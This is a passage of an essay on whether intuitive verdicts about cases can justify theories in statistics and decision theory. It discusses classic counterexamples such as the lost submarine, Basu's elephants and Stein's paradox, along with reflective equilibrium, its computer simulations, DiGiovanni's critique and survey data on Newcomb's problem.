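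The earliest failure works better than the average because it carries all the information the data contain about θ. Any three failure times whose earliest is 12 lead to the same Bayesian answer, whereas the average also depends on how long the other two devices lasted. Jaynes knew this, and said that the two schools would have agreed if the frequentist had used the earliest failure. He was attacking the belief, common among statisticians at the time, that an interval needs no justification beyond its long-run success rate. The case refutes that belief, but it counts against only one frequentist procedure, since another passes the same test. Loredo grants that a frequentist who noticed the problem could probably find a better procedure, but replies that the Bayesian calculation finds the right one automatically. That advantage is real, though much smaller than the example first seemed to show.

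The philosopher Mayo's *In Defense of Neyman-Pearson Theory* (1981) gives a similar reply to a different case. Suppose an observation X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ. A standard 95% interval for θ runs from X to 20X, so an observation of 10 gives 10 to 200. Now suppose we know that θ is at most 15. The interval then includes every possible value of θ, so it makes no sense to be only 95% confident in it. Mayo answers that this may still be the best two-sided interval, but doubts that a two-sided interval suits the changed problem.

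An interval that contains only impossible values may still be useful to some people. In *Frequentist and Bayesian confidence intervals*, the physicist Zech compares two reports of a particle's mass, one giving it as 0 and the other as between −2 and −1 electronvolts, both with 68% confidence. No mass is negative, yet Zech considers the second report more valuable, presumably because it preserves how far off the measurement was, which other physicists need to know to combine it with their own. Zech generally dislikes classical intervals, so this judgment isn't a defense of a favored method. An engineer who wants to know when the chemical ran out has no such use for an interval of impossible values, so how bad the interval is depends partly on what someone wants it for.

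### The lost submarine

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) adapts an example that goes back to 1939. A 10-metre submarine has lost contact with its support ship, and its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along. Two bubbles rise to the surface, each equally likely to come from any point along the submarine. The rescuers can drop only one line, so they need to work out where the hatch is.

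No bubble can appear more than 5 metres from the hatch. If the bubbles are d metres apart, the hatch must therefore lie within 5 − d/2 metres of the point midway between them. Bubbles that are far apart locate it precisely, and bubbles that are close together reveal little. Four statisticians on board each propose a 50% interval centred on the midpoint:

| Procedure | Distance either side of the midpoint | Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 | Bubbles at 0.5 and 9.5 |
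|---|---|---|---|
| Average-based | 1.46 | −0.2 to 2.7 | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| Bubble to bubble | d/2 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| Most powerful | d/2 if d is below 5, otherwise 5 − d/2 | 1 to 1.5 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Bayesian | half of (5 − d/2) | −1.1 to 3.6 | 4.75 to 5.25 |
| *Everywhere the hatch could be* | 5 − d/2 | −3.5 to 6 | 4.5 to 5.5 |

All four procedures give intervals that contain the hatch half the time in the long run. The bubble-to-bubble interval does so because the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch half the time. But when the bubbles are half a metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere along a stretch of 9.5 metres, and this interval covers only half a metre of it. Among all pairs of bubbles that far apart, the bubble-to-bubble interval contains the hatch about 5% of the time, the average-based interval 31% and the Bayesian interval 50%. When the bubbles are 9 metres apart,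 the three non-Bayesian intervals are certain to contain the hatch, although they are still labelled 50% intervals.

Frequentists rank procedures with the same success rate by their power, which is how often they exclude false values. The most powerful procedure excludes any given false location more often than the other three do. Yet it gives the same interval, 1 to 1.5, for bubbles at 1 and 1.5 as for bubbles at −3.5 and 6. With the widely spaced pair, the hatch must be in that interval, but with the close pair it almost certainly isn't.

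As in Jaynes's case, a frequentist can find a better procedure. The distance d between the bubbles has the same probabilities wherever the hatch is, so a frequentist may treat d as given and calculate how often an interval contains the hatch among pairs of bubbles that far apart. For such pairs, the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 − d/2 metres of the hatch. It is within half that distance half the time, which gives the same interval as the Bayesian method. A comment printed with the statistician Kiefer's *Conditional confidence statements and confidence estimators* (1977) suggests, for a problem with the same structure, that most careful practitioners would take the spread of the data into account in this way.

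This reply requires frequentists to give up more than the reply to Jaynes does. A frequentist who chooses this interval has to stop ranking procedures by power, because that ranking puts the interval below the most powerful procedure. Morey and colleagues make the same point to readers who had suggested that frequentists could adopt the Bayesian interval. So the case counts against a general standard for choosing procedures as well as against particular procedures, though frequentists can still use another standard.

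Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, would have answered differently. He said that someone who uses a confidence interval decides to behave as if it contained the true value, without concluding or even believing that it does. On this view, the 5% figure is no objection, because the 50% never applied to the rescuers' particular interval. Morey and colleagues accept this and criticize textbooks and researchers who interpret intervals as Neyman said they shouldn't. *Abraham Lincoln and confidence intervals* (2024) agrees that researchers generally shouldn't claim 95% confidence that a particular interval contains the true value. It compares the mistake to replacing "the 16th president of the United States" with "Abraham Lincoln" in the sentence "In 1860 Stephen Douglas could have become the 16th president of the United States", which turns a true sentence into a false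 one. Neyman's answer defends the theory against the example, but it would not help the rescuers, who have only one line to drop and one pair of bubbles to guide them.

The submarine example helped Morey and colleagues recognize the same problem in a published method for estimating how much of the variation in an experiment's results comes from differences between groups. With three groups of ten people, and group averages that happen to be very similar, the method can give a 68% interval of 0 to 0.01. This looks extremely precise, but the data are compatible with much larger values. If the averages are very slightly more similar, the interval shrinks to the single value 0. Morey and colleagues also found many papers that had reported unreliable intervals from this method without comment.

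### When common sense does not settle it

Loredo's other argument against frequentist methods is less conclusive. In the example, a theorist predicts that a tenth of the stars in a cluster are of type A. An observer finds 5 type A stars among 96 and wants to know whether the prediction has failed. The usual frequentist test calculates how probable a result at least this far from the prediction would be if the prediction were true, and rejects the prediction if that probability is below 0.05.

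If the observer planned to look at exactly 96 stars, the relevant probability is the chance of finding five or fewer of type A, which is 0.073. If the observer instead planned to stop at the fifth star of type A, it is the chance of having to look at 96 stars or more, which means finding four or fewer among the first 95. That chance is about 0.033. The prediction is therefore rejected under the second plan but not the first, although the observer saw the same stars.

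Loredo thinks most scientists feel that results nobody obtained have no bearing on what the observed stars show. A Bayesian analysis does not depend on those results. If the true share of type A stars is a, the probability of the data is proportional to a⁵(1 − a)⁹¹ under both plans, so the conclusion is the same.

Frequentists cannot answer this case by switching to a better statistic, because the plan affects how often any test would go wrong. But they have an intuition that competes with Loredo's. A researcher who runs the usual test after every new star, and stops as soon as the result falls below 0.05, will eventually reject a true prediction, so it seems reasonable to want to know whether the observer did that. In Jaynes's problem, statisticians of either school could deduce from the data that the interval was wrong, but here the verdict depends on what counts as evidence, which is what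 the two schools disagree about. This case is therefore closer to Newcomb's problem, in which people who take both boxes don't share the intuition that is supposed to refute them.

### Basu's elephants

The most famous example in survey sampling is a story the statistician Debabrata Basu published in 1971. A circus owner needs to know the total weight of 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. Old records show that one elephant, Sambo, was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is. The owner therefore plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

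The circus statistician objects that this isn't random sampling, so the estimate won't be unbiased, meaning right on average over all the samples that might have come up. They compromise on a lottery that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4900. Sambo wins, and the owner is about to multiply by 50 when the statistician insists on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard formula with a proof that it is the best of its kind:

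estimated total = weight of the selected elephant ÷ its probability of selection

For Sambo this means multiplying by 100/99, so the estimate for the whole herd is barely more than the weight of one elephant. In Basu's story, the owner asks what would have happened if the lottery had selected Jumbo, the largest. The statistician answers that the method would have multiplied Jumbo's weight by 4,900, and loses the job as a result.

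The estimator is unbiased, although every estimate it can give is far from the true total. If every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, the true total is 200 tonnes. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01, so its expected value is (0.99 × 4.04) + (0.01 × 19,600) = 200 tonnes.

Defenders of the estimator blamed the lottery. The formula works well when an item's probability of selection is roughly proportional to its size. If it is exactly proportional, dividing the selected elephant's weight by its probability gives the true total, whichever elephant is selected. With 50 similar elephants, each should have a probability of about 1/50, which makes the estimate 50 times the selected elephant's weight, as the owner wanted. The circus lottery made Sambo 4,851 times as likely to be selected as an elephant of much the same size, and no competent sampler would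 use the formula with such a lottery.

The statistician Jaroslav Hájek also suggested a repair for the formula, which is to divide it by an estimate of the number of elephants made in the same way:

estimated total = 50 × (weight ÷ probability) ÷ (1 ÷ probability)

With a sample of one elephant, the probabilities cancel and the estimate is 50 times its weight, even under the absurd lottery. A refined version also uses the old records. If Jumbo used to weigh 1.5 times the average, the estimate is Jumbo's present weight multiplied by 50/1.5. These estimates can be slightly biased, but most people would gladly accept that bias.

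The story, like Jaynes's, counts against a particular combination of methods. It also shows that a proof of optimality can be of very little use. The statistician's theorem was true, but it compared the formula only with other unbiased estimators, and nobody at the circus had any reason to care whether an estimator was unbiased.

### Stein's paradox

In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved a result that most statisticians found unbelievable. Suppose someone measures several unrelated quantities once each, such as a parcel's weight, a film's length and the temperature in Lima. They record how far each measurement is from an earlier guess, in units of the instrument's typical error. The errors are independent and normally distributed. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its measured value, and a film's length seems clearly irrelevant to a parcel's weight.

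Let p be the number of quantities and S the sum of the squares of the measured values. In 1961 Stein and Willard James published this alternative:

James–Stein estimate = (1 − (p − 2) ÷ S) × measured value

If the three measured values are 2, 1 and 2, S is 9 and the multiplier is 8/9, so the estimates are 1.78, 0.89 and 1.78, each a little closer to the original guess. If p is three or more, estimates made this way have a lower expected total squared error than the obvious ones, whatever the true values are and however bad the guesses were.

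The proof is short. The obvious estimates have an expected squared error of 1 each, or p in total. Expanding the square for the new estimates gives:

expected total = p − 2(p − 2) × E[sum of (error × measured value) ÷ S] + (p − 2)² × E[1 ÷ S]

Here E means the average over repeated measurements. For normal errors, integration by parts shows that the first of these averages equals (p − 2) × E[1 ÷ S]. The formula then simplifies to:

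expected total = p − (p − 2)² × E[1 ÷ S]

The amount subtracted is positive whenever p is at least three. If all ten guesses are exactly right, the expected total falls from 10 to 2. If they are very bad, S is large and the gain is tiny but still positive.

Statisticians accepted the theorem because anyone could check the proof, and because it used a measure of error they had accepted long before it led to an unwelcome result. Those who found the conclusion absurd could not find a false step. Statisticians also came to understand why their intuition had failed. Measurement errors make the measured values, on average, more spread out around the guesses than the true values are. Statisticians can estimate this extra spread from the whole set of measurements, even if the quantities are unrelated.

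The theorem concerns the total squared error, and an individual estimate can get worse. Suppose nine of ten guesses are exactly right and the tenth is wrong by five units. The James–Stein estimates reduce the expected total from 10 to about 8, but they raise the expected squared error for the tenth quantity from 1 to about 2.7. Someone who cares only about the tenth quantity should ignore the other nine. The old intuition was right about each quantity taken alone, because no estimate of a single quantity beats the obvious one for every true value. People were wrong only in assuming that the same must hold for the total.

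Common sense also revealed a real fault in the new formula. If all three measured values are 0.5, S is 0.75 and the multiplier is −1/3, so the estimates are negative even though the measurements are positive. Statisticians replaced negative multipliers with zero and proved that this reduces the expected total error further.

Stein's result is awkward for Bayesians too. With a flat prior like the one in Jaynes's problem, the Bayesian estimate of each quantity is its measured value. So a prior that looks sensible in one dimension gives estimates in three or more dimensions that another method beats on average, whatever the true values are. As with the frequentist interval, the problem lies in one version of the approach. A Bayesian can instead use a prior that concentrates the true values around the guesses, which also pulls the estimates towards them.

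### What statisticians had besides intuition

The same measure, expected squared error, agrees with common sense about the elephants but not about Stein's quantities. In the example with 4-tonne elephants, the typical error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate (the square root of its expected squared error) is about 1,950 tonnes, nearly ten times the weight of the herd. The owner's method would have had no error in this example, and might have been wrong by a few tonnes with real elephants. A statistician could therefore have rejected the Horvitz–Thompson estimator because of its expected squared error, without relying on any intuition about elephants.

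Simulation can also catch errors that common sense misses. KIPAC's *Tutorial*, a teaching exercise from an astrophysics institute at Stanford, uses Jaynes's problem with failures after 10, 12 and 15 days. One standard recipe keeps every value of θ that makes the data at least e^(−2) times as probable as the best value does, and is supposed to give a 95.4% interval. Here the interval runs from about 9.33 to 10. It contains only possible values and looks much like the Bayesian one, so it seems reasonable. But when students generate thousands of artificial datasets from a known θ, the recipe's interval contains the true value only about 86% of the time, while the Bayesian interval passes the same test. The recipe fails because it assumes that the probability of the data has a smooth peak, whereas here it rises steadily with θ and then drops to zero.

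In the 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris also checked Stein's result against real data. They took the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 turns at bat in the 1970 season, and used a version of the James–Stein formula to pull each average towards the group's average. They then compared the raw and adjusted averages with how the players did over the rest of the season. The total squared error of the raw averages was about three and a half times that of the adjusted ones.

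All of these checks depend on a judgment about what to measure. Zech, who also thinks simple examples bring insight, begins by listing what physicists need from an interval. For instance, more precise measurements should get shorter intervals, and physicists should be able to combine results from different experiments with little loss. Someone who rejects a requirement can reject the verdicts that follow from it, just as someone who cares about only one of Stein's quantities can ignore the total. But statisticians can often agree on a requirement before they know which method it favours, and then a proof or a simulation can surprise them all. Decision theorists can also calculate exactly how much money a one-boxer will make, but causal decision theorists deny that this is the right measure of a rational choice.

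## What does reflective equilibrium justify?

Decision theorists have no agreed measure of success like expected squared error in statistics. They mostly have theories and verdicts on cases, and each seems to need support from the other. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that this can be enough, because general rules and particular judgments can justify each other. Philosophers now call agreement between the two "reflective equilibrium", and many appeal to it to defend the use of intuitive cases.

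### From Goodman to Rawls

Goodman proposed the idea to explain how inferences are justified, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* People defend an inference by showing that it follows a good rule, and Goodman held that a good rule is one that fits the inferences people accept. For example, the rule "whatever has always happened so far will always happen" implies that a 90-year-old who has woken up every morning so far will never die. Nobody accepts that inference, so the rule has to change. In other cases people are more attached to the rule and give up the inference. Goodman held that when nothing more needs to change, the rules and the inferences have all the justification they need. He knew that this reasoning was circular but considered the circularity harmless.

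John Rawls named reflective equilibrium and brought it into ethics with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He began with considered judgments, the ones people make when they are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. These don't have to concern particular cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry quotes his remark that people have them "at all levels of generality". Judgments are the views a person actually holds, and a principle is a proposed summary of them. In decision theory, "cooperate with your twin" and "don't choose an act just because it is good news" can both count as considered judgments, while EDT is a candidate principle.

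According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reflective equilibrium is usually a coherentist account of justification. A belief is justified if it fits with the person's other beliefs after reflection, during which any of them may have to change. Foundationalists, by contrast, hold that some beliefs need no support from others.

An equilibrium between judgments and principles alone is narrow, and could be little more than a tidy version of what someone already thought. A wide equilibrium also has to fit the person's background theories, such as views about what people are like, and hold up against the best arguments for rival principles.

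### One round of adjustment

Suppose someone starts with the considered judgments that the agent should smoke in the smoking lesion and cooperate with a psychological twin. They first try EDT, which implies that the agent should cooperate but not smoke. They are more confident in their judgment about smoking than in EDT, so they switch to CDT, which implies that the agent should smoke but defect against the twin.

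Many causal decision theorists stop here and give up the judgment about the twin. Their principle and their remaining judgments then agree, so they are in narrow equilibrium. Someone else may keep that judgment and switch to FDT, which implies that one should both smoke and cooperate. This person is in narrow equilibrium too, at least until they hear about Bomb, where FDT implies that one should take the box that contains a bomb.

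Wide equilibrium makes FDT harder to accept even before Bomb comes up. Someone who thinks they are a particular human being, and not a procedure that could run in two places, would have to give up either that belief or the theory. So background beliefs can count against a theory that fits every verdict. They might also help to choose between two theories that fit the known verdicts equally well, a problem Beck and Jahn left open. But this works only if people do not adjust these beliefs to suit their favourite theory.

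### Carnap and permitted departures

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a different task, explication, which is to replace a vague concept with an exact one. The new concept should be exact, fruitful, simple and similar to the old one, though the similarity need not be close and simplicity matters least. People can use a fruitful concept to state many general truths, such as scientific laws or theorems. In one of Carnap's examples, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but zoologists adopted a concept that excludes them because they could make far more true generalizations about the animals it did cover.

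Reflective equilibrium also allows people to abandon intuitions, but only if they conclude that those intuitions were mistaken. The zoologists needed only a concept that served zoology better, even if sailors had used the word "fish" correctly. By the zoologists' standard, it is not a serious objection to logical induction that it captures non-dogmatism only partly, since the criterion is exact and yields many theorems from one condition.

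The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject. Someone facing Newcomb's boxes wants to know what to do, and an exact substitute for "rational" helps only if they have a reason to care about the substitute. Designers of an artificial agent may have such a reason, because they need some precise specification, but they still have to decide what they want it for. Replacing concepts can also be combined with reflective equilibrium. Brun, a philosopher who has worked on both, recommends using reflective equilibrium to revise contested concepts such as democracy, instead of looking for a fixed core that all sides share.

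### Coherent mistakes and doubtful starting points

In 1980 Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued that people can be in reflective equilibrium and still reason badly. Many gamblers think that after a run of heads a fair coin is more likely to land tails. They bet accordingly, and if someone states the general rule, they accept it. Stich and Nisbett found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught the rule. The gamblers' inferences agree with their rule, but surely neither is justified.

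Defenders of wide equilibrium reply that the gamblers have not considered enough. If tosses of a fair coin are independent, five heads followed by a sixth and five heads followed by a tail each have a probability of 1/64. A gambler who accepts independence must give up the rule, and one who doesn't can look at records of real tosses. This reply is good for coins but less reassuring for Newcomb's problem, where no record of results would show a causal decision theorist that taking both boxes is irrational. Stich and Nisbett themselves suggested that what matters is the equilibrium of the relevant experts, but the experts on decision theory disagree.

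Others object that agreement among beliefs is worth little if none of them was credible to begin with. A set of prejudices could be perfectly coherent. Relying on considered judgments is meant to exclude the worst prejudices, but a calm and disinterested person can be prejudiced too. Galan Tames (2018), in *Intuitions about Cases and Principles*, answers that we should give some credence to whatever seems plausible, that judgments about cases can seem as plausible as principles, and that at the outset we have no reason to think they are systematically unreliable. If so, both deserve equal weight until we find such a reason. Psychologists have since looked for one experimentally. Galan Tames's answer puts the burden of proof on the critic, which seems fairer for everyday moral judgments than for judgments about infallible predictors.

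### Simulating the search for equilibrium

It is hard to assess these replies while "agreement" and "adjustment" remain vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, therefore built a computer model. A topic is a fixed set of N sentences, together with their negations and the logical links between them. An agent has commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The agent tries to maximize a score:

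score = (0.35 × account) + (0.55 × systematicity) + (0.1 × faithfulness)

Account measures how well the theory matches the current commitments. It equals 1 − (a/N)², where a goes up by 1 for each commitment the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory the agent has not accepted. Faithfulness is 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of initial commitments the agent has dropped or reversed. Systematicity is 1 if the theory has a single principle, and otherwise falls as the number of principles grows relative to the number of sentences they imply. The agent picks the best theory for its commitments, then the best commitments for its theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes.

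To apply the model to the decision theories, let the six sentences be "EDT is correct", "CDT is correct", "FDT is correct", "smoke", "cooperate with the twin" and "avoid the bomb", and let the agent start by accepting the last three, which are the verdicts. EDT contradicts only the first verdict, CDT only the second and FDT only the third. Whichever theory the agent adopts, it gives up one verdict and accepts the rest of what the theory implies. Account and systematicity are 1, faithfulness is 1 − (1/6)², and the score is about 0.997. The three theories tie, so the model's rules require the agent to choose among them at random.

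The agent could instead keep all three verdicts as separate principles and reject every theory, but systematicity would then fall to 1 − (2/6)² and the score to about 0.94. This option scores higher than adopting a theory only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. Which theory wins also depends on the choice of cases. If the agent also starts with the verdict that Parfit's hitchhiker should pay, FDT wins, because it still contradicts only one verdict while the others now contradict two each. If the agent then adds the verdict that one should take both boxes when both are transparent, the theories tie again, with each contradicting two verdicts.

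Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on a topic with seven sentences. From 500 random sets of initial commitments, the agent reached the highest possible score 95% of the time. In 75% of those successes it also reached a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. In another 500 runs, where they varied the weights instead, the two figures were 88% and 65%. They conclude that philosophers can spell out reflective equilibrium consistently, which some critics had doubted. The model does not show that an agent in equilibrium has true beliefs, since the score does not depend on truth.

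Later simulations assigned two agents with different initial commitments to each of 13,000 random topics. Of the 26,000 agents, 13,621 could reach at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these could reach only one. In 2,444 pairs, both agents had exactly one full equilibrium, but they shared it in only 648 pairs, or about 27%. The agents did move closer together, as only 7% of the pairs of initial commitments were compatible, compared with 31% of the pairs of final ones.

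A further test started from every possible set of initial commitments on each of 30 topics. On one topic, 1,143 starting points led to only 22 different full equilibria, so the process excludes a great deal. Yet on all 30 topics, every sentence was true according to some full equilibrium and false according to another. The results also depend on the weights. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four versions of the model in 576,000 setups and found that performance depended so much on the details that they could draw no general conclusion. All four versions were good at removing contradictions, but rather few of the final states were full equilibria.

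*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a simulation of ten agents to study when a whole community would agree. The agents consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as the details of a story about whether Emma knows she has a diamond in her pocket. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features in which other cases may differ from it. With YYYN at the centre and a tolerance of a quarter, the rule covers YYYN and the four cases that differ from it in one feature. Some cases come with an intuition. If the intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can move the centre, change the tolerance, drop the intuition or postpone the case.

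Suppose an agent with this rule has the intuition that NYYY should count too. Moving the centre to NYYN or to YYYY would be an equally small change, and either new rule would include both NYYY and the old centre. But the two new rules differ on six other cases. Two agents who start with the same rule and intuition can therefore end up with different rules without either making a mistake.

Agents who started with different rules failed to converge on even a handful of equilibria. Agents who started with the same rule also diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each intuition added a possible conflict. They stayed close only if they also shared such things as the order of the cases, the relative importance of the features and the way they resolved conflicts. Arranging the intuitions around one necessary feature helped only when the agents had intuitions about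 few cases.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that real people should not do better, because the model's simplifications make equilibrium easier to reach. That is plausible for each person separately. But one simplification, that agents never reclassify a case, makes every early choice permanent. Real people can revise their choices, and might undo some of the differences. They can also talk to each other, which the simulated agents could not, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that to help a good deal.

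Some philosophers accept that several equilibria can be justified at once. This is reasonable if the aim is to understand one's own commitments, and the simulations suggest that it would not make every view acceptable. It is less helpful for choosing a decision theory, because the rival theories people want to choose between are among the views that remain acceptable.

### DiGiovanni's argument against verdicts

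All of these models give an agent's initial verdicts some weight. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that these verdicts should carry no weight as justification. He imagines a friend who has been playing a dice game at a casino. The friend couldn't work out the odds, but it seemed obvious that they should play, so they concluded that the winning outcomes must be the likely ones. This reasoning is clearly backwards, because the odds should determine whether to play.

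DiGiovanni thinks that decision theorists make the same mistake when they choose a theory because it gives the right verdicts. Reasons justify an act, and a reason is something about the situation that makes the act worth choosing. The verdict "I should choose A" only means that there are decisive reasons for A. If those reasons exist, they already justify choosing A, and if they don't, the verdict is false. Either way, the feeling that one should choose A is not a further reason to choose it.

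Calling something a reason, unlike calling it a verdict, does not imply that a deeper reason lies behind it. "If A would certainly cause better consequences than B, prefer A" seems compelling by itself. Both reasons and verdicts can be general or particular. For example, "the other player will cooperate if and only if I do" is a reason about one case, while "never pay a mugger" is a general verdict.

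In an example based on Pascal's mugging, a stranger who has proved that everything they say is true asks for $5,000 that would otherwise go to a malaria charity. In return, they will roll a trillion-sided die and, if it shows a seven, turn the whole accessible universe into a utopia. Most people feel that they should refuse. A decision theorist might explain this by putting an upper limit on utility, so that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a utopia is worth less than the donation. DiGiovanni objects that a utility function is supposed to express how much someone values things, so it shouldn't be chosen just to get the desired answer. One should ask directly whether a utopia is less than a trillion times as good as saving a life. If it is not, and no other reason for refusing holds up, then only the feeling supports refusing.

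Verdicts can still help people find reasons. The verdict that the agent should smoke points to the thought that choosing is not about managing the news. The verdict that twins should cooperate points to the logical guarantee that they will act alike. But acting on that guarantee also looks like managing the news, so people have to decide which consideration is more convincing. DiGiovanni would accept FDT's answer, that the agent is a procedure running in both twins, if there were independent grounds for this view of agents. It would be backwards to adopt the view because it makes cooperation the right choice.

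DiGiovanni gives examples of arguments that avoid this mistake. Joe Carlsmith has argued that if physics fixes both the past and the future, it is no stranger to see oneself as making a difference to the past than to the future. Wolfgang Spohn has argued that someone who deliberates in front of Newcomb's boxes is discovering a decision they had already made. On his view, that decision could have influenced the predictor, so even CDT recommends taking one box.

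The strongest remaining defence of verdicts is that they may be evidence of good reasons that nobody has put into words. Andreas Mogensen takes roughly this view of an argument that we have no idea whether giving to a malaria charity does more good in the long run than granting the wishes of sick children. Mogensen cannot say what is wrong with the argument, but is inclined to infer that one of its premises is false. DiGiovanni replies that a gut feeling is good evidence only if feedback has trained it or somebody has checked its track record. People do get feedback when reasons are easy to state, because they often find the reason soon after noticing the verdict. They have had much less practice with reasons that take years to find, and once everyone has thought hard about a case, those are the reasons a verdict would have to predict. DiGiovanni could not think of many examples of such reasons.

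### Replies to DiGiovanni

DiGiovanni argues that coherentists can accept all this. They can say that reasons justify each other by fitting together and still leave verdicts out. But a coherentist may answer that the argument confuses what makes an act worth choosing with what makes a belief about the act justified. The claim that somebody stole a bicycle does not make anyone the thief, but a person who finds a cut lock can be justified in believing it before they have a suspect. That belief then counts against any theory on which nobody took the bicycle. In the same way, a justified belief that decisive reasons favour cooperating would count against CDT, even if nobody could yet name the reasons.

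This reply shows that the first part of DiGiovanni's argument is not enough, but it does not show that verdicts are justified, because the owner of the bicycle has a cut lock and the decision theorist has only the intuition. The point about feedback addresses whether the intuition is any evidence of hidden reasons, so the argument depends mostly on that point.

In *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, DiGiovanni argues that the same demand for feedback does not apply to intuitions about reasons, because only predictions need a track record. A chess grandmaster's sense that White is winning is good evidence, unlike a beginner's, because thousands of games have trained it. Someone who finds it arbitrary to give unequal probabilities to symmetrical outcomes, by contrast, is expressing a standard rather than making a prediction. However, DiGiovanni grants in a footnote that for people who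 believe in objective normative truths, expressing a standard amounts to predicting one of those truths. Such people have no better feedback about reasons than about verdicts, so for them the demand for feedback seems to count against both kinds of intuition.

A commenter on that essay proposed that these intuitions are about the meanings of words. If so, verdicts on cases could be good data, since speakers know what they mean by "rational", and could help us judge whether an exact concept is similar enough to the old one in Carnap's sense. DiGiovanni replied that someone who understands the word "bad" but doesn't see why suffering is bad is mistaken about values, not language. The proposal also has the awkward consequence that people who take one box and people who take two have no real disagreement if they mean different things by "rational".

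A reader of DiGiovanni's main essay also argued against letting verdicts and principles justify each other. Because people's intuitions differ, the method seems to imply that there is no single truth about how to choose, and the reader thought it unwise to build in that assumption. But people who start from different intuitions can be justified in believing different things even if only one of them is right.

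There is at least one possible example of a reason that took decades to find. In 1978, Gibbard and Harper argued against the combination of taking one box and smoking, but many people went on feeling that one should do both. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares offered a reason for the combination, based on the predictor's model of the agent. If this is a good reason, people's intuitions were tracking something that nobody had clearly stated. But DiGiovanni doubts that it is, because it depends on a view of agents that FDT's supporters seem to have chosen to fit their verdicts. The example therefore persuades only those who already accept the reason.

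A better test would check intuitions in cases where the answer later becomes clear. In a discussion of *When Intuitions Are Useful*, one reader objected that this is pointless, because we don't need intuition where we have another standard. Another replied that we could calibrate our intuitions in those cases and then use them where we have no other standard. Statistics offers some test cases, since common sense was right about Basu's elephants and wrong about Stein's estimates. In decision theory, people would have to record their verdicts before anyone had found reasons for or against them, then see how often the reasons found later supported them. DiGiovanni would take such a record seriously but has not seen one.

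## How reliable are intuitions about these problems?

Researchers can test whether people agree about these problems and whether they keep their verdicts after thinking them over. Neither test measures accuracy directly, because people can all make the same mistake and keep making it. But disagreement limits how accurate their verdicts can be overall. If Newcomb's problem has one right answer and people split evenly over it, half of them are wrong.

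### How far people agree

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed academic philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. In 2009, 31.4% of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes, and 21.3% toward taking one. The other 47.4% took neither side. (Among everyone who filled in the survey, including students, 38.9% said they did not know the problem well enough.)

For Newcomb's problem in 2020, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives one box 31.19%, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by specialism, gives two boxes 39%. These shares exclude people who skipped the question or did not know the problem, which partly explains why both are higher than in 2009. Respondents in 2020 could also endorse combinations of views more freely, so PhilPapers counts only uncombined answers when it compares the two years. The balance between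 the two sides changed little. One-boxers made up about 40% of the philosophers who took a side in 2009 and about 44% in 2020, so if there is one right answer, at least two in five of those who took a side were wrong in each survey.

Specialists agree more. Of the 48 decision theorists in the 2020 sample, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. They may have seen something that others miss, but people who find causal reasoning natural may also be more likely to enter the field, where they learn the arguments for two boxes early on. *Philosophers and atheists break for two-boxing*, a forum post by a one-boxer, treats the difference between students and faculty as a reason to reconsider. In 2009, 40 of 217 philosophy undergraduates (18.4%) favoured one box and 35 (16.1%) favoured two, too few to show which way untrained opinion leans. Comparing students with faculty also can't separate the effects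 of learning from those of selection.

Outside philosophy, taking one box seems to be more popular. In 1974, 652 readers of *Scientific American* sent in their answers, and 74% of them would have taken one box. They chose to write in, so they may not be typical. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried the problem in a laboratory. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes and criticizes their experiment. After several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, 40 participants read that a computer program had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 points or nothing. Supposedly, 92% of earlier participants who took only Box B had found the points there, compared with 17% of those who took both. By those figures, taking one box was worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points on average, and taking both was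 worth 20 + (0.17 × 250) = 62.5. Of the 40 participants, 65% took one box.

The program did not exist. Neal points out that only about a dollar was at stake and nobody had much reason to think for long. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary people will take one box when they believe in a predictor that is good but far from perfect.

Shafir and Tversky also offered an explanation that should worry one-boxers. In their prisoner's dilemmas, some people defected when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they did not know it. Perhaps one-boxers would likewise take both boxes if they knew whether Box B was full or empty, but uncertainty stops them from thinking through either possibility. A one-boxer can answer that knowing the contents changes the problem, since the choice is then no longer evidence about the money. This answer works for someone who has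 thought about the evidence, but it is doubtful that most of the participants had.

### Savage corrects his own answer

People who disagree at first might still come to agree after reflection. The most famous attempt to bring an intuition into line with a theory took place after a conference in Paris in 1952, where the economist Maurice Allais put some choices to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage was then working out his axioms for expected utility theory. In the version that Savage later published, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are:

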